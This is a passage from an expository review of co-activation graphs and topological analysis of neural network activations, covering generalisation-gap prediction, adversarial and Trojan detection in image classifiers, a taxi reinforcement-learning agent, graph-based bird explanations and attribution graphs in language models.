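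Betti numbers count the features of the shape. The first, $\beta_0$, counts the separate pieces. At a threshold above 0.8, the six-node graph has six pieces, one per node. It has four at 0.8, two at 0.7 and one at 0.4, when the bridge between $b$ and $c$ appears.

The next Betti number, $\beta_1$, is the number of holes. Three neurons that are all joined to each other count as a filled triangle, so a hole needs a loop of at least four. Suppose four neurons form a ring in which neighbours correlate at 0.5 and opposite neurons at 0.1. When the threshold falls to 0.5, the four edges of the ring appear and enclose a hole. At 0.1, the edges across the ring appear and divide it into triangles, which fill the hole. Higher Betti numbers count enclosed cavities in more dimensions.

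Researchers usually convert each correlation $r$ into a distance, such as $1-r$, and record the distances at which a hole appears (its birth) and disappears (its death). In the example, these are 0.5 and 0.9. The difference, 0.4, is the hole's life, and the average, 0.7, is its midlife. A persistence diagram plots the birth and death of every feature. A hole has a long life, lasting over many thresholds, only if neighbouring neurons correlate strongly and opposite ones don't.

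This takes a lot of computation, because a graph with 3,000 nodes has 4.5 billion possible triangles. *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* proposes a faster method, borrowed from brain research, that also tracks connected components and cycles over the whole range of thresholds.

### Estimating test error without a test set

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Measuring it normally requires labelled images the network has not seen. In *What Does It Mean to Learn in Deep Networks?* (2019), Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues proposed that the topology of the activations could show whether a network would generalise. They connected neurons whose correlation exceeded a threshold and tracked the Betti numbers, which count holes and cavities, during training. These counts helped show when a network stopped learning general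 patterns and began to memorise its training images, which is a good time to stop training.

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, turned this into a numerical estimate. They average each filter's map, compute Pearson correlations over the training data, and find all the holes as the threshold changes. The average life $\lambda$ and average midlife $\mu$ then predict the gap:

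$$\widehat{\text{gap}} = c_1\lambda + c_2\mu + c_3$$

Subtracting this estimated gap from the training accuracy gives the estimated test accuracy. Fitting the three constants requires other trained networks with known gaps, so the method still needs test data at that stage.

The paper's formula uses the correlation itself as the distance, which would connect the least correlated neurons first. The text describes the opposite, so the program probably used a distance that falls as the correlation rises.

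They tested six kinds of network on object recognition, two on recognising facial movements, and two on labelling every pixel of an image. To get a wider range of gaps, they trained each network on 100%, 50% and 30% of the data. The gap had an average correlation of −0.76 with life and 0.82 with midlife, so networks that generalised well tended to have holes that appeared early and lasted long. The estimates were off by an average of 8.45 percentage points for object recognition, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for labelling pixels.

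This method is far less accurate than using a labelled test set, although Corneanu and colleagues call the two equally accurate. If a network has a true accuracy of 75%, an estimate from 10,000 labelled test images is wrong by about 0.35 points on average. Seventeen labelled images would be enough to match this method's average error of 8.45 points.

Those errors come from leaving out one trained network at a time, so the regression had usually been fitted to other networks trained on the same data set. Leaving out a whole object recognition data set raised the average error to 10.5 points, and the error for one small network on CIFAR-100 was 22.46 points. There is also no comparison with a simple guess, such as the average gap of the other networks. The amount of training data and the difficulty of the data set both affect the gap, and a method that merely detected these from the activations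 could appear to predict generalisation.

### A later check on 150 networks

Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, repeated the test on networks from a public competition. They used 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 networks of another convolutional design trained on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The comparison is much better than in the earlier papers because all the networks in each group had the same data set, so its difficulty could not explain the differences between them. The check isn't independent, however, since Corneanu and two of his co-authors on the earlier papers took part.

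They used $1-|r|$ as the distance, where $r$ is the correlation over 2,000 training images. Because the full calculation was too slow, they sampled 3,000 neurons from each network, favouring those that were the most active for at least one image. They did this 20 times per network and combined the results.

The table gives the $R^2$ for each measure, which is the share of the variation in the gap that the measure explains. A measure with an $R^2$ of 0 predicts the gap no better than always guessing the average, and one with a negative $R^2$ does worse. The other three measures won the competition.

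| Measure | CIFAR-10 networks | SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|
| Topology of the activation graph | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Robustness to altered images (Always Generalize) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Consistency of internal representations (Interpex) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Graph of internal representations (BrAIn) | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Topology came second on both sets. The comparison somewhat favours topology, because Ballester and colleagues tried 33 versions and reported the one with the best test score on each set. The best versions used the averages and standard deviations of births and deaths, rather than the lives and midlives from 2020. Robustness to altered images looks safer for practical use, because it did well on both sets and doesn't need a graph.

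Network depth may also explain the high score on SVHN. Depth strongly influences the gap, and the topological measures divided the networks into clean clusters by depth. A regression on depth alone would show how much of the 0.93 comes from the graph, but the paper doesn't report one. Its plots offer some evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation, since among networks of the same depth, those with a smaller gap still tended to have higher average deaths and less variation in deaths.

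In the six-node graph, pieces merge at distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, so the average death of a piece is 0.32. If the neurons were less correlated, the pieces would merge at larger distances and the average would be higher. Ballester and colleagues interpret a higher average as a possible sign that neurons have learned more varied features, which could help a network generalise. But neurons in an untrained network might also have low correlations, so varied activity can't be sufficient for good performance.

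The result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. In the 2020 study, networks with a small gap tended to have a low midlife, the average of birth and death. In the later study, their holes tended to die late. Both can be true of the same network only if its holes are born early enough to lower the average despite their later deaths.

### Adversarial images and hidden triggers

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Corneanu and colleagues also used the topology of activations to detect such images in 2019. Because a graph of correlations needs many inputs, it seems better suited to detecting a batch of adversarial images than a single one. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology (2017)* avoids this problem by building a graph for each image instead of correlating activations over a set. It detected adversarial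 images on MNIST with at least 98% accuracy, but that doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who designed images to evade it.

Comparing networks can also reveal tampering. In a Trojan attack, an attacker adds a small trigger to some training images and mislabels them. For example, a 9 with a white mark in the corner might be labeled 0. The trained network classifies ordinary 9s correctly but classifies any 9 with the mark as a 0. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, found significant differences between the persistence diagrams of clean and Trojaned networks. The Trojaned networks had long-lived loops that connected early layers with late ones, which the researchers interpret as shortcuts from the trigger to the output.

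This interpretation is plausible because the late neurons that change the prediction must depend on early neurons that detect the mark. But a loop is made of correlations, and several different loops can represent the same hole. Switching off the early neurons in the loop would test whether they carry the trigger. Zheng and colleagues also prove that a clean and a Trojaned network can have very different diagrams, but they do this by constructing one pair of tiny networks, so the proof doesn't cover Trojaned networks in general.

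The choice of inputs matters here too. The initial analysis included images with the trigger. If the sample has only clean images, the neurons that detect the trigger may stay inactive and not show up in the graph. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report that a version of their detector that needs only a few clean images did better than existing methods.

### Graphs for chosen inputs

Researchers can also compare two graphs of the same network, each built from a different set of inputs. Any difference between the graphs must come from the inputs, because the learned weights are the same. But the difference may only show that the two sets of inputs vary in different ways. In a set of truck photographs taken on roads, for instance, asphalt hardly varies, so a filter for asphalt would lose many of its edges even though the network processes asphalt the same way.

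The topological measures seem fairly insensitive to the choice of inputs. Ballester and colleagues also built graphs from images of one class at a time, for the networks with the highest and lowest accuracies. Most of the persistence diagrams resembled those for all classes together. This makes the measures robust to unbalanced data, but less useful for finding what a network does differently for one class.

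Selani and Tiddi's earlier study extended co-activation graphs from classifiers to autoencoders, and Gross and Spieker take their definition of an edge from it. An autoencoder can detect anomalies because it reproduces unusual inputs badly. Its outputs are reconstructed values rather than classes, so its graph has no class nodes to help interpret the communities. One could instead compare a graph of normal inputs with a graph of anomalies, but anomalies are rare. If one input in 500 is anomalous, a sample of 10,000 contains only 20 anomalies, and correlations computed from those 20 would have a standard deviation of 0.23 between unrelated neurons.

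### The taxi agent

Gross and Spieker faced a similar problem with reinforcement learning. Their main example is a simulated taxi that must pick up passengers and take them to their destinations before it runs out of fuel. The network receives the taxi's position, the passenger's location and destination, the fuel level, the number of completed jobs and a few other features. For each possible action, it outputs a Q-value, which is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action.

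To choose the inputs, they start from the initial state of the simulation, ask the trained network for its action, and add every state that could follow. They repeat this for each new state until they find no more. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability that the taxi completes a given number of jobs. The relevant set has 12 states for the requirement that the taxi certainly completes one job, and 206 for two jobs, because the first passenger's trip is always the same and later ones vary.

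They built a graph from each set and ran PageRank and Louvain on each graph. In another comparison, they divided the 206 states into critical and non-critical ones. A state is critical if its highest and lowest Q-values differ by at least 100, which means the choice of action matters a lot.

| Set of states | Number | Modularity | Layer of the top-ranked neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing one job | 12 | 0.29 | Hidden layer 1 |
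| Completing two jobs | 206 | 0.25 | Hidden layer 3 |
| Critical | 22 | 0.25 | Layer 4 |
| Non-critical | 184 | 0.23 | Layer 3 |

The communities for one and two jobs overlapped by about 97%, and those for critical and non-critical states by about 93%. Gross and Spieker conclude that largely the same regions of the network handle both sets in each comparison. In a second simulation, with a cleaning robot, the modularities for two requirements were 0.37 and 0.35, the communities overlapped by 95%, and the input features ranked in the same order.

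All the taxi states in this semi-global explanation come from successful behaviour. Without a graph for states from which the taxi fails, the comparison can't show which patterns are specific to safe decisions.

### Cutting the top-ranked inputs

The taxi's input features are also nodes, so PageRank ranks them too. For two jobs, the top features were the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs. When Gross and Spieker cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25. They explain that there are four possible destinations, so a taxi without the destination input will go to the right one a quarter of the time.

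The top features for completing one job were the fuel level, the $x$-coordinate of the destination and the number of completed jobs. Cutting all three lowered the probability of completing one job to zero.

These tests are more direct evidence than the graph alone, because they change the network and measure what happens. But the ranking is useful only if cutting the top features does more damage than cutting others, and Gross and Spieker report no comparison with cutting low-ranked or randomly chosen features. A taxi would probably fail without its own coordinates, whatever their PageRank.

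The two results also suggest that removing fuel caused most of the drop in performance in the one-job test. After losing the destination and the number of completed jobs, the taxi still completed two jobs a quarter of the time, so it must have completed the first at least that often. The one-job test also removed fuel, and the taxi never completed the job. Removing one feature at a time would show whether the other two mattered.

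Their high ranking is also odd because the first passenger always has the same destination. This input therefore can't vary during the first trip, and a constant has no correlation with anything. Both it and the number of completed jobs could vary only in states where the first job is over and the next passenger has appeared. Their rankings therefore depend on at most a few of the 12 states, or on how the program handled constant columns.

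### Can 12 states support a graph?

The sampling-error rule gives correlations between unrelated neurons a standard deviation of 0.30 with 12 inputs, 0.22 with 22 and 0.07 with 206. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the rule assumes independent inputs and the 12 states come mostly from a single trip, on which the fuel level falls at each step. Any two neurons whose activations rise steadily along the route will correlate strongly, even if they have nothing else in common.

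Small samples also raise modularity. Over $n$ inputs, the correlation of two neurons is the cosine of the angle between two vectors in $n-1$ dimensions. If we divide this space in half, neurons with a small angle between them usually end up on the same side, so more than half of the positive edge weight falls inside the two groups. For a large number of unrelated neurons, in a graph that keeps all positive correlations, this gives

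$$Q \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(n-1)}}$$

Louvain should do at least as well as this arbitrary division if it searches effectively.

| Comparison | Modularity from noise | Difference from noise | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job and two jobs | 0.12 and 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Critical and non-critical | 0.09 and 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In both comparisons, the smaller set has the higher modularity, as expected from sampling error alone, and the reported difference is smaller than the difference noise could produce. These figures are only a rough guide, because noise doesn't simply add to real structure and the paper doesn't state whether it used a threshold. But they are enough to reject the conclusion that neurons interact more strongly in critical states or during the first job.

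The community overlap is harder to dismiss. If the graph for 12 states were mostly noise, its communities should not match those for 206 states so closely. The match also can't come from putting nearly every neuron in one community, because a modularity of 0.29 means the largest community has at most 84% of the total strength. The communities seem fairly stable, although Gross and Spieker don't explain how they calculated the overlap, and the 12 states may be among the 206.

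A fairer test would draw 12 of the 206 states at random, build a graph, and repeat this a thousand times. If a modularity of 0.29 were common among these graphs, the first job's result would not be unusual. Drawing 12 consecutive states from a single trip would be stricter, because it would reproduce the gradual changes along the route. For the critical states, one could draw random sets of 22 in the same way and check how often the top rank goes to a neuron in another layer.

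## Explaining one prediction from a neighbourhood

Comparing whole graphs requires at least a small set of inputs, because a single input has no co-activation graph of its own. But someone who wants to know why a classifier mistook a particular albatross for a blue jay has only one photograph.

Brain researchers avoid this problem because a scan of one person contains many moments, while a photograph corresponds to only one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* (Abrate et al., 2023) uses a separate graph for each person and can explain a classification in terms of that graph's edges. For one patient in an autism data set, the explanation is that a classifier would have called the brain typically developed if it had shown less activation in the frontal lobe and more co-activation between certain other regions.

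### Three ways to bring in a single input

The simplest way to explain one prediction is to take the graph for the whole data set and keep only the neurons that are active on that input. Suppose an image activates $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the six-node example and the network classifies it as $X$. The edges $a$–$b$, $a$–$X$, $b$–$X$ and $b$–$c$ remain. A researcher can narrow this down to the neighbourhood of $X$, which contains $a$ and $b$ within one edge, and also $c$ within two. In a large graph, one edge is about the practical limit. The CIFAR-10 graph has 92 edges per node, so two steps could in principle reach all 4,012 nodes.

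The image determines only which nodes remain, while the edges are the same for every image. An edge of 0.7 between $a$ and $X$ means that the two usually rise together, and it would still be 0.7 if $a$ had no influence on this prediction.

Another way is to split each correlation into the contributions of single inputs. A Pearson correlation is an average of products:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_{ik}z_{jk}, \qquad z_{ik} = \frac{a_{ik}-\bar{a}_i}{\sigma_i}$$

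Here $a_{ik}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $k$, and $\bar{a}_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are that neuron's average and standard deviation over all inputs. The product $z_{ik}z_{jk}$ is the contribution of input $k$. For the two neurons and five inputs used earlier to illustrate correlations, the contributions are:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 2.54 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

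Input 4 contributes most because both neurons reach their highest activation on it. Input 1 contributes the second most, although both neurons have their lowest activation on it. A large contribution can therefore mean that both neurons had unusually low activation on the same input, which most people would not call co-activation.

A more basic limitation is that a graph of contributions from one image contains no more information than a list of which neurons were active and how strongly. In a network with 4,012 neurons, all of the roughly 8 million contributions are calculated from the neurons' standardised activations. Any two neurons that are both above their averages have a positive edge, and so do any two that are both below, so community detection on the positive edges would just return these two groups. The graph becomes useful only when compared with the usual correlations. For example,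 if two neurons correlate at 0.8 over the data set but have a contribution of −1.5 on this image, they normally go together but don't here, which might be a clue to a mistake.

The remaining option is to add the image to the graph as a node and connect it to the neurons it activates. *Generating Local Textual Explanations for CNNs* (Horta and Mileo, 2022) uses this approach to produce short written explanations of individual mistakes.

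### Adding images and bird attributes to the graph

Horta sets out the full procedure in his thesis. Each image becomes a node with edges to its predicted class and its correct class. The image also needs edges to neurons, but connecting it to all of them, with the activations as weights, would produce a very large graph. VGG-16, the network in his experiment, has 4,224 convolutional filters, so 11,788 images would need about 50 million edges to the filters alone. Activations also differ in size between layers, which would bias any algorithm that uses the weights.

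Horta therefore standardises each activation, as in the formula above, and applies a threshold. A neuron scores 1 if its activation is well above its average, −1 if it is well below, and 0 otherwise. Only neurons that score 1 get an edge to the image. He takes the threshold from earlier work and doesn't state its value, although it has a large effect on the graph. If activations followed a normal distribution, a threshold of one standard deviation would connect an image to 16% of the neurons, and a threshold of two would connect it to 2%.

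Discarding the neurons with −1 loses the same kind of evidence as discarding negative correlations. A network may give "black tern" a low score because the activation of a filter for black feathers is unusually low, and this graph cannot represent that.

The next step connects each class node to the entry for that species in WhatBird, a database of birds. Each entry has edges to attribute values, such as "brown" for the primary colour. The photographs in the data set also have attribute annotations, so each training image gets direct edges to its own attribute values. A new image has edges to neurons but none to attributes. Horta's method predicts the missing edges by link prediction, which uses the existing edges to score how likely a missing edge is.

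For this step he removes the class and species nodes. Otherwise an algorithm could go from the predicted class to the species and get its colours without using the neurons.

### Scoring a missing edge

The simplest score is the numerator of the Jaccard similarity, the number of neighbours that two nodes share:

$$CN(x,y) = |N(x)\cap N(y)|$$

The Adamic–Adar score gives less weight to shared neighbours that have many edges, because sharing them is less distinctive:

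$$AA(x,y) = \sum_{u\in N(x)\cap N(y)}\frac{1}{\ln|N(u)|}$$

In the six-node example, $X$ and $c$ share only $b$, which has three neighbours, so their Adamic–Adar score is $1/\ln 3$, or about 0.91. The logarithm keeps the penalty for well-connected shared neighbours mild, so one with 10 edges adds 0.43 and one with 92 edges still adds 0.22. Both scores are also coarse in a small graph. Of the eight missing edges in the example, four score 0.91 and the other four 0.

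Neither score would work on the bird graph. A new image has only neurons as neighbours, and an attribute value has only training images, so the two never share a neighbour. The shortest path between them has three edges, running from the new image to a neuron, then to a training image that also activates that neuron, and then to one of that image's attribute values.

Horta uses personalised PageRank, which can follow paths of any length. It differs from ordinary PageRank in that the random jumps always lead back to the starting node $s$:

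$$PPR_s(i) = (1-d)\,\delta_{is} + d\sum_j A_{ij}\frac{PPR_s(j)}{s_j}$$

Only the first term is new. In it, $\delta_{is}$ is 1 for the starting node and 0 for all others.

The score favours nodes that are popular from every starting point. In the bird photographs, brown is the primary colour of 1,443 birds and pink of only 27, so almost any walk will reach "brown" more often. Horta corrects for this by dividing by ordinary PageRank:

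$$\text{Link}(i,v) = \frac{PPR_i(v)}{PR(v)}$$

where $i$ is an image and $v$ an attribute value. The table shows the calculation for a walk from $X$ in the six-node graph, with $d = 0.85$.

| Node | Personalised PageRank from $X$ | Ordinary PageRank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 0.315 | 0.144 | 2.18 |
| $a$ | 0.238 | 0.163 | 1.46 |
| $b$ | 0.248 | 0.192 | 1.30 |
| $c$ | 0.096 | 0.202 | 0.47 |
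| $d$ | 0.054 | 0.154 | 0.35 |
| $Y$ | 0.050 | 0.144 | 0.34 |

$c$ scores highest among the nodes with no edge to $X$. The correction also moves $a$ ahead of $b$, because part of $b$'s score comes from how well connected it is in general.

It isn't clear how much the correlations between neurons matter for the bird predictions. Suppose a neuron has edges to 100 correlated neurons, with an average weight of 0.4, and edges of weight 1 to the 1,000 training images on which it is unusually active. The walk would then go from this neuron to another neuron only about 4% of the time. Nearly all the predictions would come from training images that activate the same neurons as the new one, which is a form of nearest-neighbour classification and needs no co-activation graph. Repeating the experiment without the edges between neurons would show how much they matter.

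### From a score to a sentence

To explain a mistake, Horta first lists the attributes that differ between the correct species and the predicted one. According to WhatBird, the black-footed albatross is mainly brown and the blue jay mainly blue, so primary colour is a possible cause. The program then compares the image's score for "brown" with its score for "blue". If "brown" is higher, the image has the albatross's colour, so the program rejects primary colour as a cause. Otherwise, the program accepts it.

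The program inserts each accepted attribute into two fixed templates. The factual text states that the network classified the bird as a blue jay because it identified the primary colour as blue instead of brown. The counterfactual text states that the network would more likely have recognised an albatross if the primary colour had been brown. If the program accepts several attributes, it joins them with "and".

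The program compares only two values, so it has to treat a grey bird as either blue or brown. A more serious problem is that the word "because" makes a causal claim that comes entirely from the template. The procedure establishes that the two species differ in an attribute and that the image's active neurons resemble those of blue birds more than those of brown ones, but it doesn't measure whether those neurons raised the "blue jay" output.

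### Which attributes the method could tell apart

Horta tested the method on CUB-200, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. He fine-tuned a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet to 86% accuracy on the birds, giving it only the photographs and the species names. For each of five attributes, he took pairs of values and checked how often the value with the higher score matched the annotation of a test image.

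| Attribute | Average accuracy | Easiest pair | Hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary colour | 81.4% | not listed | not listed |
| Colour of underparts | 83.4% | pink or white, 99% | purple or pink, 45% |
| Colour of upperparts | 82.5% | purple or black, 99% | purple or pink, 55% |
| Colour of nape | 81.5% | not listed | not listed |
| Bill shape | 77.4% | hooked or all-purpose, 95% | curved or hooked, 58% |

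Horta attributes the low scores to values that look alike. This explanation fits orange and red (64% for underparts and 60% for upperparts) and grey and black (66% for both), but not green and orange upperparts, which the method distinguished only 64% of the time.

The high scores are hard to interpret because the colours are unevenly represented. With 1,443 brown birds and 27 pink ones, a program that always predicted "brown" would be right 98% of the time. The correction for popularity discourages this, but reporting accuracy separately for each colour would show whether the method recognises rare colours.

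Horta doesn't compare these results with those from looking up the predicted species in WhatBird and reporting its colours. The network names the right species for 86% of the images, so the look-up should be right for roughly as many, or more, because some wrong species share the right colour. The true figure could be lower, because individual birds don't always match their species' entry. Still, 81% to 83% is not obviously better than the look-up would achieve.

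The look-up would be useless for explaining mistakes, because it would list every attribute on which the two species differ as a cause. Horta's method might partly share this flaw. When the network mistakes an albatross for a blue jay, its later neurons probably respond much as they do to blue jays. The walk then reaches training images of blue jays, most of which are annotated "blue". Removing the class nodes doesn't prevent this, because the training images of a species still form a group. A graph with only the earlier layers would be less prone to this problem.

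Another problem is that Horta counts a prediction as correct if it matches the photograph's annotation, whereas the factual text is about what the network detected. If the network mistook a brown bird for a blue one, a faithful method should output "blue", which Horta would count as an error. The two standards differ mainly on misclassified images, which are the only ones the method explains.

### The albatross and the tern

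For the explanations in the main text, Horta uses only pairs of values with an accuracy above 80%. He chose the examples at random and checked by eye whether the attributes in the text were visible in the photographs. This is the result for the albatross:

| Attribute | Black-footed albatross | Blue jay | Predicted for the image | Cause of the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill shape | hooked seabird | all-purpose | hooked seabird | rejected |
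| Primary colour | brown | blue | blue | accepted |
| Underparts | brown | white | white | accepted |
| Upperparts | brown | blue | blue | accepted |
| Nape | brown | blue | brown | rejected |

The blue and white are visible in the photograph, so the text describes the bird as it appears. The two rejected attributes also show that the method did more than copy the blue jay's entry.

In the other example, the network mistook a black tern for an elegant tern. The program accepted white underparts and a white primary colour as causes and rejected bill shape, nape and upperparts. Apart from a small area on the wings, the bird in the photograph is more white than black.

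The appendix has eight more explanations. Most involve a bill or colour that is easy to check by eye, but one attributes the prediction to an all-purpose bill instead of a dagger-shaped one, and Horta admits that these are hard to distinguish in the image. The method was only 65% accurate on this pair, below the 80% he required for the explanations in the main text.

An attribute visible in the photograph may not have caused the mistake. The network may have reacted to the background or the bird's posture, which are not among the five attributes. If blue water activated the same filters as blue feathers, the program could give the bird's colour as the cause. Looking at the photograph can show whether the bird has an attribute, but not whether that attribute caused the mistake.

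### Testing the counterfactuals

A counterfactual can be tested more directly, because it is a prediction about what would happen if the image were different. It is written as text, which an image classifier can't process, so Horta and colleagues tried editing the photographs with generative adversarial networks, which can change one attribute of an image. They then ran the edited images through the classifier. In these preliminary tests, the edits affected the original misclassifications, but less strongly than they had expected.

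Horta blames the poor resolution of the generated images and the difficulty of changing several attributes at once, and planned to repeat the tests with newer image generators. His explanation is plausible, but the result would look the same if colour contributed little to the mistakes. One could distinguish between these explanations by editing attributes that the program had rejected. If changing the shape of the albatross's bill affected the prediction as much as turning its feathers brown, the accepted attributes would matter no more than the rejected ones.

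Even a successful edit would show only that the combined change was sufficient. The albatross text lists three colours, and changing just one might be enough. Horta says the method can't yet measure the contribution of each attribute.

He did no user study, leaving that to later work. He also didn't switch off any of the neurons that link an image to an attribute, which would have tested whether the explanation is faithful to the network. User studies are often missing in this field. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) criticises this and reports ratings of 30 counterfactual scenarios from 206 people on eight criteria. Automatic scores are not a safe substitute, since Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, warn that researchers know too little about what the usual scores capture. For the bird texts I would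 test faithfulness first, because people could easily find "blue instead of brown" clear and convincing even if the network had reacted to the sea.

The method also depends on annotated images and a suitable database, which few subjects have. Dos Santos and Mileo (2024) use a general commonsense knowledge graph to find relations between concepts that an image classifier has learned, which might reduce this dependence. But their work does not address single predictions.

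### Graphs of visual words

Other researchers have built graphs for single images without correlating neurons. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues, 2020) starts from the activations of all filters at one position in a layer. It groups these lists of activations into clusters called visual words, so each position in an image gets one word per layer. One word might stand for vertical stripes and another for vegetation. Assigning a word to each position keeps the location information that averaging a filter's map discards.

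Edges connect words in successive modelled layers. Suppose $s$ is a word in a later layer and $t$ a word in an earlier one. The score of $t$ as an explanation of $s$ is

$$S = Q_t \,\ln\frac{P(t\mid s)}{P(t)}$$

$Q_t$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in the part of this image that feeds $s$. $P(t)$ is how common $t$ is in general, and $P(t\mid s)$ is how common it is in the regions that feed $s$. If $t$ fills 2% of all positions but 10% of those that feed $s$, the logarithm is 1.61, and four occurrences give a score of 6.4. The count comes from the single image and the probabilities come from many others, so the graph changes with the image but still uses reliable statistics. Starting at the predicted class, the program selects the highest-scoring words in the layer below, then repeats this for each of them, down to the first modelled layer.

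VGG-16 classified one photograph of a pineapple as a swing. In the layer nearest the output, the most influential words were a vertical rope shape, sand and foliage. The rope shape came from vertical stripes in the layer below, which came from isolated vertical lines. ResNet-50 classified the same photograph correctly, and its main words covered the pineapple itself. This kind of explanation is more informative than a list of bird colours because it shows where in the image and in which layers the mistake arose.

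The researchers named the words by looking at sample patches, so the method still relies on the human interpretation that Horta wanted to avoid. The edges are still statistical associations. The formula treats neighbouring positions as independent, although nearby patches of an image usually look alike, so it counts much of the evidence several times. Konforti and colleagues checked that the words preserve the information needed for classification. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a simple classifier that used only the word counts of the last modelled layer came close to the network's error rate of 8.8%. But they didn't remove the ropes from the image to see whether the swing disappeared.

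### Replacing the part that caused the error

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, did run such a test. For each class, they find the four most important visual concepts, such as the grill, bumper, wheels and ladder of a fire engine. The graph for an image contains the concepts that appear in it, with edges for their relative positions. They train a second network to reproduce the classifier's output from these graphs, and use its gradients to calculate how much each concept and edge counts for or against a class. These values can help explain why the classifier chose ambulance and why it didn't choose fire engine, for example because the wheels don't look like those of a fire engine.

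They then edited 119 images that the image classifier Xception had misclassified. They replaced the concept that counted against the correct class with a better example from another image of that class. They also ran two controls.

| Change to the images | Still misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| Harmful concept replaced with a random patch | 117 |
| Good concept replaced with another good one | 115 |
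| Harmful concept replaced with a good one | 5 |

This is much stronger evidence than a visual check, because the edited images went through Xception itself rather than the second network that imitates it, and the controls rule out the possibility that any edit would have the same effect. However, the successful edit may have worked simply because it added a convincing piece of a fire engine, which replacing one good part with another does not do. Pasting the same wheel into a different part of the image would test whether it matters that the edit replaced the wheels the explanation picked out.

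Ge and colleagues also used their graphs to diagnose a fault they had planted. They trained a network on buses, tanks and other military vehicles, showing each type from only one angle. The network correctly classified 50% of a test set with mixed angles. For most of the misclassified images, the graphs showed that the vehicle's parts fitted the correct class but their arrangement did not. Adding 450 training images of military vehicles from all three angles raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 from the original angle left it at 50%.

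### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025, follow the computation further. Their nodes are tokens (pieces of the input text), possible outputs and, in between, learned features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's activations. A second network learns these features so that only a few are active at once.

The second network is usually a transcoder, which predicts the output of one block of the model from that block's input. A sparse autoencoder, the older tool, reconstructs the block's output from the output itself, so it can show which features are present but not how the block produced them. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two on an image generator six times, and each time transcoders were as accurate as autoencoders or slightly more accurate with the same number of active features.

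*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that process both images and text, describes how to calculate the edges. The researchers replace the blocks with transcoders, run one input and freeze every nonlinear part of the model at the value it had for that input. What remains is linear, so the influence of each feature on each later one is a fixed number. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) writes it, the edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ is

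$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is its influence on $t$. The edges that enter a node add up exactly to its value before its own nonlinear function. If two features have activations of 2 and 1 and influences of 0.5 and −0.8, they contribute 1.0 and −0.8, and the total is 0.2. Unlike Horta's graph, this one keeps the evidence against an output. The researchers then drop the smallest edges, and experts pick out the part of the graph that explains the answer.

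The sums are exact only for the replacement model, which approximates the real one. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model took information from one token rather than another. The replacement is also linear only around the given input, so switching off a strong feature in the real model may not have the effect the edge predicts.

Researchers also disagree about cross-layer transcoders, which write to several later blocks at once. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training them and building attribution graphs from them, while *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a post which argues that training these transcoders encourages unfaithful circuits. This could happen when the model computes something in two steps, because a feature that writes directly to the later block can represent both steps as one, and the graph would then omit the intermediate step.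 Researchers therefore still have to change features in the real model to confirm an attribution graph.

### What a neighbourhood adds

Unlike an attribution graph for one input, a neighbourhood in a co-activation graph shows how one prediction compares with the rest of the data. It can show that two neurons that usually fire together did not do so on this image, or that the image activates the same neurons as many photographs of blue birds. Those photographs also make it possible to attach words to the neurons automatically. An attribution graph can show that a feature added 1.0 to an output, but someone still has to look at other inputs that activate the feature to say what it means.

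Unlike a neighbourhood, an attribution graph gives the direction, sign and size of an effect on this particular output, at least in the replacement model. A neighbourhood includes neurons that later layers don't use, and it doesn't show whether a neuron pushed the prediction towards a class or merely tends to be active when the class is likely. It can support the claim that an image activates neurons that are usually active for blue birds, but not the claim that the network predicted blue jay because of the blue in the image.

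A researcher could combine the two kinds of evidence for the albatross. They would first calculate how much of the score comes through each neuron on the walk from the photograph to "blue". They would then set the most important of these neurons to their average activations, measure the change in the "blue jay" output, and repeat the test with neurons that don't lead to "blue" but are equally active and in the same layers. If the output fell clearly more in the first case, Horta's sentence about the blue feathers would have some causal support, although it would take a separate test to rule out filters that respond to blue water.

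## Co-activation graphs in transformers and language models

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a text as a sequence of tokens, and each neuron has an activation for every token. A text of 500 tokens therefore provides 500 observations of each neuron, so a single text can have its own co-activation graph, unlike a single photograph. These graphs are harder to interpret than those of image classifiers because they are much larger, they often have no class nodes, and many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things.

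### Choosing nodes and combining tokens

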